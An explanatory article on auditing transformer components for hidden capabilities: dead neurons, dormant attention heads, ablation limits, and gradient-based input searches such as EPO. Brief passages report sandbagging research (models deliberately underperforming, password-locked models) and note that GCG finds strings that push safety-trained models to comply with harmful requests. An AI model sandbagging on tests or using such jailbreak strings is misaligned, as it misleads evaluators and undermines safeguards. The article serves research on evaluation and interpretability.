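# Adversarial Probing for Hidden Capabilities in Neural Network Components

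## What it means for a component to have a hidden capability

Adversarial probing for hidden capabilities is the search for things that a neural network, or one part of it, can do but does not do on ordinary inputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers design this procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. Anyone who wants to know what a trained network can do therefore has to examine it, usually by running it on a collection of test inputs. A part of the network that stays inactive on all of them might still respond strongly to an input nobody thought to include. The search is "adversarial" because the auditor deliberately chooses inputs, often by mathematical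 optimisation, to provoke responses that ordinary sampling misses.

Hidden capabilities matter most for safety testing. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model whose abilities do not show up in those tests could be deployed with too few safeguards.

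### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which every layer then reads from and adds to. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every part contributes by addition, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the final scores as a sum with one term for each part, apart from a rescaling step.

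Attention heads and neurons add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at that position. A neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple function, which in many models returns zero for anything below a threshold.

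Take a residual stream of only three numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands) and a neuron with weights 1, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 4. Its activation is

max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 4).

For a token with the vector (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum is 3, which is below the threshold, so the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. For a token with the vector (2, 2, −1), the sum is 7 and the activation is 3, so the neuron adds three times its output vector to the residual stream. If that output vector is (0, 1, 0), the stream becomes (2, 5, −1), and every later layer receives the changed vector. An auditor whose data contained only tokens with vectors like (1, 1, 0) would have recorded the neuron as always inactive.

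Single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as images of cats and images of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are axes in the space of a network's internal states. A state's position along a direction may encode a quantity, such as how positive a sentence is. Much of what networks represent fits this picture, but there are exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circuit is a set of components that carry out one task together. Here, "component" means any neuron, head, direction or small group of these.

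### Removing and replacing a component's activity

Ablation removes a component's contribution so that researchers can measure how the output changes. They can replace the component's value with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Zero is the crudest choice because it can push the network into states that never arise in normal use, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence about what the component does.

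Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt that the model completes with "Italy". Copying in the output of one layer's neurons from a different run changes the completion to "France". Roughly, ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component, and patching tests whether the component's state is enough to produce the behaviour.

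Ablation can miss hidden capabilities. On the token (1, 1, 0), the example neuron is already zero, so setting it to zero cannot change the output. The auditor therefore learns nothing about what happens at (2, 2, −1).

### Three claims of absence

When a component stays inactive during a test, an auditor might conclude that it was inactive on the data tried, that no input can activate it, or that the whole model lacks some capability. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

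A component that stays inactive on a dataset may still be able to activate on other inputs. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found many neurons in the OPT family of language models that never activated in a varied text sample of more than 20 million tokens. They noted that these neurons might be unable to activate, or might correspond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

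The claim that a component cannot respond covers every possible input, so finding more inputs that fail to activate it will not prove the claim. A limit on the values the component receives can prove it. For the example neuron, if the earlier layers always keep each number in the residual stream between −1 and 1, the weighted sum can never exceed 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the neuron always stays at zero. The claim also depends on which internal states the model's inputs can produce. An auditor can write the vector (2, 2, −1) directly into the model, but perhaps no text produces this or any other vector that activates the neuron, in which case nothing a user types could activate it.

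A model can have a capability that does not depend on the component under study, so showing that the component lacks it does not show that the model does. Whether the model lacks it also depends on what "capability" means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the usual view among practitioners, that a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions under which it does so reliably. Those conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of sampling the output and any surrounding software. On this view, one failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because it may succeed reliably under other conditions.

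Harding and Sharadin also require that a model's success not be a coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Changing 34 to 35 reveals the coincidence, because the model still answers 57. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (pushing the internal state along a direction) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

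In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. Direct changes to the model's internal state produced small blue circles substantially earlier in training than the ordinary prompt did. In these toy models, then, the capability was present before the ordinary prompt could elicit it. The researchers hypothesize that the same is true of large models.

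### Why a capability can look absent

The simplest reason a capability stays hidden is that its trigger is rare. A trigger is an input, or a feature of one, that makes an otherwise silent component or behaviour appear. Some of the neurons that Voita and colleagues examined activate only on a single word and its variants, such as "weather" and "Weather". In text without that word, they look the same as neurons that cannot activate at all.

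A component's capability can also be hidden because it matters mainly in a specialized domain. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) reports attention heads that matter little in general but a great deal for addition, code or non-English text, with different heads important in each case. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Meta's Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia prose and active on computer code.

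A component can also look unimportant because another one does the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated one layer of attention heads and found that a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect head by head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found imperfect compensation for many heads in the later layers. An auditor who ablates such a head and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the head does little.

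Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that other components switch on when one is deleted. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. They reduced the signal in those neurons gradually instead of deleting it, and measured the response of 81 directions later in the networks. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and the contributions of 52 of the 68 moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Straight lines fitted at three settings also predicted the response at intermediate settings reasonably well. If a component switched on only when another failed, its response should instead stay flat and then rise.

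On this account, an ablation releases an influence that was already present. The evidence comes from one kind of task and one well-known circuit in an older model, GPT-2 Small, and the linear relationship holds only within the range of values that the neurons naturally take. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to treat every change after an ablation as a dormant backup becoming active.

Prompting or training can also suppress a capability. A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, whether because of instructions, training or its own strategy. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then failed questions that it readily answered under control instructions. The instruction does not change the weights, so the difference must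 lie in the network's activity. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern of relations among attention heads reorganises under sandbagging, and that this change can guide attempts to recover the capability.

Training can suppress a capability unintentionally. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, which may stop the model from showing the knowledge without removing it. Researchers also suppress capabilities on purpose for experiments, by training a "locked" model to show a known capability only when a password or other cue is present. Supplying the password confirms that the model still has the skill, so inability does not explain poor results without it.

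### What finding and not finding can show

One reproducible trigger is enough to show that a component has a capability. A failed search shows only that the methods used found no trigger among the inputs they could reach, because the claim that a capability is absent covers every possible input, and there are far too many to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token inputs.

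Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better scaffolding (the tools and procedures around a model), it exploited 71% in one attempt each, and all of them when it had several attempts. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, similarly argues that a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

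Elicitation is the attempt to make a model show capabilities it does not show by default. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists methods including better prompts, external tools and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even good elicitation may miss a capability if researchers examine only the model's output text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that some capabilities can be detected in a model's middle layers or output probabilities but not in its sampled answers, though it does not suggest that this is common.

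A successful probe also needs careful interpretation. The response has to recur and persist when the input changes in ways that should make no difference. If the auditor altered the network's internals and not just its input, the alteration may have produced the behaviour. A skill displayed in one setting may not carry over to another.

Failure, for its part, is worth something when the auditor knows the search's miss rate, the share of capabilities known to be present that it fails to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the capability is present, and m the miss rate. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability after it finds nothing is

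pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Starting from p = 20%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 11% if it misses half of what is there, and to about 1.2% if it misses 5%. But an auditor can measure the miss rate m only on capabilities that somebody already knows about, and it may be much higher for the others. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled method for telling whether elicitation has got the most out of a model.

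### Two meanings of "probing" and the order of work

In much of the literature, "probing" means training a classifier on a network's internal states. To find out whether a layer encodes sentiment, a researcher records its states on positive and negative sentences, trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the states contain the information but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it. A powerful classifier may also have learned the task itself. In "adversarial probing", the word means searching for inputs that reveal a response. Bereska and Gavves use "probing" only for the classifier method and discuss optimising inputs for a neuron as "feature visualisation". The terms "classifier probe" and "adversarial search" distinguish the two methods.

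It makes sense to begin an audit of a component with the steps that take the least effort. The auditor first runs the model on ordinary data and lists the components that look inactive. The auditor then searches for inputs that activate a chosen component and, if someone has proposed an account of what the component does, for inputs that contradict that account. If these searches find nothing, a classifier probe may still find information that the model does not express, and changing the component directly may reveal a capability. Because direct changes can create the behaviour they seem to reveal, the auditor then runs controls. The auditor also has to judge how much it means when a search finds nothing. Testing the search on models with planted capabilities provides a miss rate, and statistical methods estimate how likely a behaviour is when no search has found it. For some components,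 a mathematical proof can rule out the response the auditor was looking for.

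## Surveying ordinary data for components that look inactive

An audit begins by running the model on a large, varied collection of text. The auditor records how active each component is at each token and lists those that are never active. This survey takes little compute because the model only has to process the text. Voita and colleagues surveyed models with up to 66 billion weights on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time.

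The auditor's choice of text, token positions and threshold for inactivity can each greatly change the list of components that look inactive. For attention heads, the choice of what to measure can too.

### Neurons that never fire

Voita and colleagues examined the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. They used more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems, computer code, parliamentary proceedings, legal texts and biomedical abstracts. An OPT neuron returns exactly zero below its threshold, so it counts as active whenever its value is not zero, and as dead if it never activates on the data examined. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead.

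The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The other neurons in those layers fired rarely. Many detected a single word, like the one for "weather", and the largest model had 5,351 of these. The researchers suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns such as individual words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to particular patterns.

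The many word detectors in the same layers suggest that some of the dead neurons have rare triggers. The survey cannot distinguish a neuron whose trigger never appeared from one that cannot fire, because both have zero activation on every token. Zero activations over 20 million tokens limit how often a neuron could fire on similar text, but not on other kinds of text.

The 350-million-weight OPT model had no dead neurons. Unlike the other OPT models, it rescales its internal vectors after each attention and neuron layer instead of before. The number of dead neurons in one model is therefore a poor guide to the number in another, even within the same family.

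An auditor can at least estimate how many neurons are on the list only because their patterns are rare. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a "recovery rate" for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few of many possible directions. The rate is the share of inactive directions in one stretch of data that become active in the next. Each stretch covered 10 to 50 million tokens, because single-batch counts often marked rare but meaningful directions as dead.

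In that work the autoencoder was still training, so some recoveries may reflect changes in its weights. A finished model's weights are fixed, so if the auditor splits the survey text in two and a neuron is silent in the first half but fires in the second, the neuron just fires rarely. If many of the silent neurons fire in the second half, more text would probably shorten the list further.

### Position in the text

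While studying dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that never activated except at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They then looked for other neurons whose activity depends on position. If a neuron fires on a fraction f of all tokens and on a fraction fₚ of the tokens at position p, the mutual information between its activity and position is

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ],

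where T is the number of positions, here 2,048. The value is zero when position does not help to predict whether the neuron fires. The researchers called a neuron positional if its value exceeded 0.05. Some positional neurons fire only before or after a certain point, and others fire in repeating bands. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons with shifted bands together cover every position.

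This cutoff misses the neurons that prompted the investigation. Under the formula, a neuron that fires at the first five positions and nowhere else scores about 0.02. To find such neurons, an auditor should count activity at the opening positions separately.

A neuron that fires only late in long documents will look dead if the survey uses short texts, and so will one that fires only on opening tokens if the auditor discards them. Auditors still have a reason to discard at least the special marker that begins each text, because a neuron that fires on the marker but on no actual words may otherwise be left off the list of neurons that look inactive. Voita and colleagues excluded the marker when they identified word detectors, because many neurons activated mostly on it.

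Recording only the last token, where the model produces its answer, inflates the list much more. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave BLOOMZ-7B the same questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons were inactive at the last token in all ten. On a test of factual recall, fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed inactive across all the questions. Fewer than 0.8% were inactive at every token of a single question.

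### The threshold for silence

Most current language models lack the exact zero activations that made OPT easy to survey. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these models typically use the smooth functions SiLU and GELU, which return small negative numbers for negative inputs. The auditor must therefore decide how close to zero counts as inactive.

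In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) called a neuron dead if its value stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all the data. They used five datasets, including questions, film reviews and online comments, and examined the first, middle and last layers. In the first layer, 23.35% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.51% in Phi-2, but only 0.05% in Llama-2-7B, 0.02% in Mistral-7B and none in two Qwen2.5 models.

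The fixed threshold may account for part of this gap. For an input of −2, OPT's activation function returns 0, Phi-2's GELU returns about −0.05, and the SiLU function in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models returns about −0.24. The same input therefore counts as inactive in OPT and Phi-2 but active in the other models. Setting the threshold relative to each layer's typical activity avoids some of this problem.

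Singh and Sajjad also found that storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to shrink a model, hardly changed the share of dead neurons. In OPT-6.7B's first layer, 23.43% of neurons were dead at 4-bit precision. An auditor could get a similar count from a compressed copy, although the dead neurons may not be the same ones.

The share of activations that are zero differs from the share of neurons that are dead. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.73% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a recent model whose neurons do return exact zeros. This could happen with no dead neurons if each neuron fired on about 7% of tokens.

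Inspecting the weights can also reveal neurons that look inactive, and it requires no data. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, *Stochastic activations* (2025) found many neurons whose input weights were less than a thousandth of their layer's average size. Such a neuron barely responds to any input of ordinary size. Small input weights are therefore better evidence of inability than inactivity on a dataset, though a proof would also need a limit on the size of the inputs the neuron can receive.

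### Recent counts

In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) looked for dead neurons in two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developers had trained both models with Muon, a popular algorithm for updating weights. In their own experiments, Dewulf and colleagues found that Muon can give some neurons persistently tiny updates, so these neurons never learn to do much.

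Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, had about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, or roughly 1%. They were concentrated in the early layers, and fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer after the tenth were dead. In Laguna-XS.2, which has 33.4 billion weights, about 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead.

In both models, more than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all three kinds of data: web text, computer code and mathematics. Dewulf and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons contribute little to any computation, and are not just specialized for material missing from some of the datasets. Together with the explanation from training, this result suggests more strongly than the OPT survey did that dead neurons are unable to activate, rather than responding only to rare inputs.

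But their test relied on averages. They called a neuron dead if its root mean square activity (the square root of the average squared value) was below 5% of the median in its layer and it also received very little of the training signal. A neuron that fires on one token in a million, at 20 times the median neuron's root mean square, has a root mean square of 20 × √(1/1,000,000), or 2% of the median. It therefore meets the activity criterion for a dead neuron despite responding strongly to its trigger. The researchers present the counts as preliminary.

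Developers can also produce dead neurons as a side effect of making a model more efficient. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens. Some of those neurons might fire in a longer survey, such as the one of OPT.

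### How an attention head goes dormant

Attention heads need a different test because a head's attention weights always add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of the weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* explains how a sink can switch a head off. Before averaging, the head converts each token's vector into a "value vector", which is what that token contributes to the output. In heads with a sink, the first token's value vector is unusually small. Suppose that it has length 0.02, that the other value vectors have length 1, and that the head puts 97% of its weight on the first token. The length of the output is then at most

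0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.05,

or a twentieth of a typical value vector. A head is dormant when, as here, it adds almost nothing on the current input but could add more on another.

The researchers first studied the mechanism in a one-layer model with a single attention head. Its training text consisted of characters drawn at random according to fixed probabilities, except that after any of three trigger characters, the text repeated the character just before the trigger. The head put its attention weight on the character to be copied when it was at a trigger, and on the first token everywhere else. Removing the head made the model worse than random guessing at copying but did not affect its other predictions.

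Their analysis also suggests why training produces sinks. When the model already predicts well without the head, anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Training then moves attention towards the first token and shrinks that token's value vector, and each change reinforces the other.

The mechanism accounts for the head in Llama 2-7B (head 25 in layer 16, counting both from zero) that is dormant on Wikipedia text, where it puts most of its attention weight on the first token, and active on GitHub code, where it does not. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the model's next-token predictions became much worse on GitHub code and barely changed on Wikipedia.

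An auditor who surveyed only Wikipedia would have listed this head as inactive, and ablating it on Wikipedia would have seemed to confirm that. The researchers report that many other heads depend on context in a similar way, though the conditions that activate them can be harder to describe.

### Measures of head inactivity

A head that attends mostly to the first token may be inactive, but so may a head that spreads its weight over several tokens with small value vectors. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures of inactivity on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Some measures used the attention weights, some the length of the value vectors and some the length of the head's output. Half compared each head with the others in its layer.

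When the researchers set each measure to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the measures flagged very different heads. Even between the two most similar lists of flagged heads, only 58% of the heads on either list were on both. Attention to the first token agreed well only with its own layer-adjusted version. Fewer than 19% of the heads that any other measure flagged were also on the first-token list.

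To test the lists, the researchers set the flagged heads to zero and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could zero 12.18% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they used attention to the first token as the measure, they could zero only 4.61%. The contrast was greatest in the OLMo-2 family, where they could zero 8.34% of the base model's heads using the best measure and 0.42% using first-token attention. The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer, which ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13.

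The 12.18% figure is an average across models, using whichever alternative measure did best on each, so an auditor who chooses one measure in advance should expect a lower number. The researchers also selected heads separately for each input, so a head they zeroed on one question may have been active on the next, and the figure does not describe a fixed set of useless heads.

The choice of data affected some measures more than others. In one OLMo-2 model, the researchers adjusted each measure's threshold on each of three datasets to flag 15% of heads. For first-token attention, the threshold ranged from 0.077 to 0.265. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on a test of physical common sense. For relative output length, the threshold ranged only from 0.435 to 0.473, and the share of flagged heads in each layer stayed much the same.

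Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed a fixed set of heads instead. They first ablated heads one at a time in three models and found that, in the deeper layers, removing the heads with the most first-token attention hardly affected MMLU scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, some early heads with strong attention sinks did matter. Ablating one head at a time can also miss the contribution of a head that has a backup.

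They then removed the quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads with the strongest sinks. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and accuracy on MMLU alone fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. The removed heads evidently mattered in ways that the average test score barely reflected, so an auditor should measure how removing seemingly inactive heads affects text prediction as well as exam scores.

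A head with a sink may still be active. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that sinks regulate the strength of a head's output and bias some heads towards nearby tokens. A head that puts 80% of its attention weight on the first token may use the other 20% to track local sentence structure.

Some recent models no longer need the first token as an attention sink. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each head has a learned sink that absorbs attention and contributes nothing to the output. In Qwen3-Next, a gate multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes both designs as gates. If a sink with no value vector receives a share a of the attention, the head's output is (1 − a) times what it would be if the other tokens shared all of the attention.

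Fu and colleagues measured each head's average gate and found a few highly active heads and many nearly inactive ones in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B. In 2-billion-weight models they trained themselves, the same heads dominated on different datasets. These results don't necessarily conflict with the Llama 2 head that is active only on code, because a head with a low average gate can still be highly active on a few tokens. For example, a head whose gate is 0.9 on one token in fifty and 0.03 on the rest has an average gate below 0.05.

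The measure also depends on knowing where the unneeded attention goes. Fu and colleagues point out that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 still receives substantial attention even though the model has a learned sink. Measuring the length of the head's output avoids this problem.

### Choosing the settings

Varied text is the most useful for finding hidden capabilities, including prose, code, mathematics and several languages. The auditor should keep a separate record for each kind, because pooling them can hide a head that is active in only one small domain. Some texts should be as long as the model accepts, and the auditor should record activity at every token, with separate counts for the opening positions.

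For each neuron, it helps to store the average value, the highest value, and the input that produced the highest value. Neurons that respond strongly to something rare will appear on a list of inactive neurons based on averages, but not on one based on maximums once the data includes their trigger. The auditor can compare the two lists and repeat the count at several thresholds to see which neurons are listed only because of where the threshold was set. For heads, the best default measure is output length relative to the layer, again with both the average and the maximum. First-token attention is still useful for explaining why a head's output is small.

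If a component is inactive on prose but active on code, the auditor already knows one kind of input that triggers it and can study what it does there. The auditor needs to search deliberately for triggering inputs only when a component stays inactive in every domain and at every position.

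## Searching for inputs that activate a chosen component

If a component doesn't activate on any input in a broad survey, the auditor can try to construct an input that activates it. Most methods change the input step by step to increase the component's activation. Researchers developed this approach on image models, where it is much easier to apply than on text models.

### From images to text

An image consists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation on the image x. The gradient of f lists, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. Each step moves the whole image a short distance along the gradient:

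x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this procedure looks for a local maximum, meaning an image that no small change can improve. A much better image may exist elsewhere.

The final image shows what the neuron responds to, so researchers call the technique feature visualisation. It can correct a misleading impression from dataset examples. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes an image neuron whose strongest dataset examples might suggest that it detects clouds against the sky. The optimised image shows that it responds to fluffy things more generally, including ropes. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the technique to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

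Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete. Gradient ascent can freely change a token's embedding, the vector that initially represents it, but the result will probably not match any token's embedding, so a user could not type it.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, found that rounding the optimised vector to the nearest word does not work. For each of 924 neurons in BERT, an older language model, they optimised a one-word input and also tried every word in the vocabulary. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most. The average cosine similarity between the optimised input and its nearest word was only 0.12, where 1 means identical directions. For comparison, "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15.

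The optimised inputs also activated the neurons more than 30 times as strongly as the best words did, averaging 42.5 against 1.3. Baeumel and colleagues tested only single words, so longer texts might narrow this gap.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar gap with longer inputs. The aim was to find 20 tokens that would push a model's internal state towards a target and make the model answer in German. With 20 freely adjustable vectors in place of real tokens, Gemma-2-2B answered in German on 97% of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B on 93%. The search over real tokens did not reach these rates.

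Free vectors can still help an auditor because real tokens are a special case of them. If repeated searches with free vectors fail to activate a component, text probably cannot activate it either. If a search succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether any text also activates the component.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, kept to real tokens and used the gradient only to decide which ones to try. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for prompts that activate a component strongly and also resemble ordinary text. It scores a prompt t of n tokens by

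L(t) = f(t) − λC(t), where C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Here f(t) is the activation, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. C is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The weight λ sets how much the search penalises unnatural text. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as within the normal range.

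The choice of λ can determine which prompt scores higher. For one neuron, one prompt had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while another had an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. With λ = 0.1, their scores are 6.99 and 9.34, so the second prompt scores higher despite being less natural. With λ = 1, their scores are 3.86 and 2.00, so the first prompt scores higher. The best λ differs from one component to another, so EPO searches with several values at once.

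To choose replacement tokens, the algorithm computes the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at each position. The predicted effect of a swap is the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the gradient is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0, 1). A token with embedding (1, 0) has a predicted effect of 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, and one with embedding (1, 1) has a predicted effect of 2. One gradient calculation is therefore enough to rank the whole vocabulary at every position. The ranking is only a guess, because it assumes the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which may be far apart.

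With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt. In each variant, replace the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
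4. Run the model on all 256 variants to get their true scores, and keep the best variant for each of the eight weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a penalty weight at random, keep only the best prompt for that weight, and rebuild the population from it.

The restarts in step 5 help because the search often gets stuck on prompts that no single swap can improve. Each restart makes the population worse at first, but after about ten rounds the prompts are typically better than before at every weight. At the end, the auditor has a range of prompts, from natural ones with modest activations to strange ones with high activations.

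With a single prompt and no penalty, the basic algorithm becomes greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023 as a way to find strings that make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. The gradient method works for any target that varies smoothly with the embeddings, including a direction or the output of a whole circuit. The same gradients can guide importance sampling, which estimates the probability of rare behaviours. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) adapts gradient ascent to find prompts that control traits such as sycophancy.

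### Getting a gradient from a silent neuron

These searches can fail at the first step if the neuron's activation is 0 on the starting prompts. The example neuron from the introduction has activation max(0, z), where z = x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 4. At the vector (1, 1, 0), z is −1, so the activation is 0. A slight change to the vector leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient is zero. The gradient then provides no basis for choosing one token over another, and if all the variants also score 0, the algorithm cannot rank them by how close they came to activating the neuron.

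The auditor should therefore optimise z, the value before the threshold. Its gradient is (1, 2, −1) everywhere. Adding half of this gradient to the vector gives (1.5, 2, −0.5), where z = 2 and the neuron fires. The principle is the same in a real search, but the auditor can change only the tokens, so the gradient has to pass back through the earlier layers to the embeddings.

Neurons with smooth activation functions need the same treatment. GELU reaches its lowest value at an input of about −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. If z is −2, lowering it further raises the activation slightly, so gradient ascent on the activation moves away from the inputs that would make the neuron fire.

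Shabalin and colleagues used a related fix when they applied EPO to features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. To activate two features at once, they added a constant to each feature's value z before applying the threshold, so that mildly negative values still produced a gradient. A constant of 3 helps when z is −1 but not when z is −5, whereas optimising z directly works at any distance from the threshold.

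### Sixty searches on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, by running EPO 60 times from different random prompts. The neuron responds strongly to phrases that introduce examples. Some of the prompts ended as follows:

| Kind of trigger | End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
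| Spanish word | "ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| Misspelling | "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Combined phrases | "ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Combined phrases | "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| Strongest found | "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

An ordinary survey could have found "for example", but it would be much less likely to find the combined phrases or the misspelling "exmaple", which also activates the neuron strongly. Thompson and colleagues suggest that several phrases each add to the activation, so a prompt that combines them can activate the neuron more strongly than any natural sentence. Below an activation of about 5, however, many prompts unrelated to examples also activate the neuron.

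The best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. An auditor who saw only the worst run would have missed the neuron's response to examples, because that response accounts for almost all activations above 5.

Repeating the search reduces the chance of missing a trigger. If each run finds a trigger with probability 0.3, ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If the probability is only 0.05, ten runs all fail about 60% of the time, and the auditor needs 59 runs to bring the chance of missing the trigger below 5%. The auditor can estimate the probability by running the search on neurons in the same layer whose triggers are already known, though a neuron that did not activate in the survey may be harder to activate.

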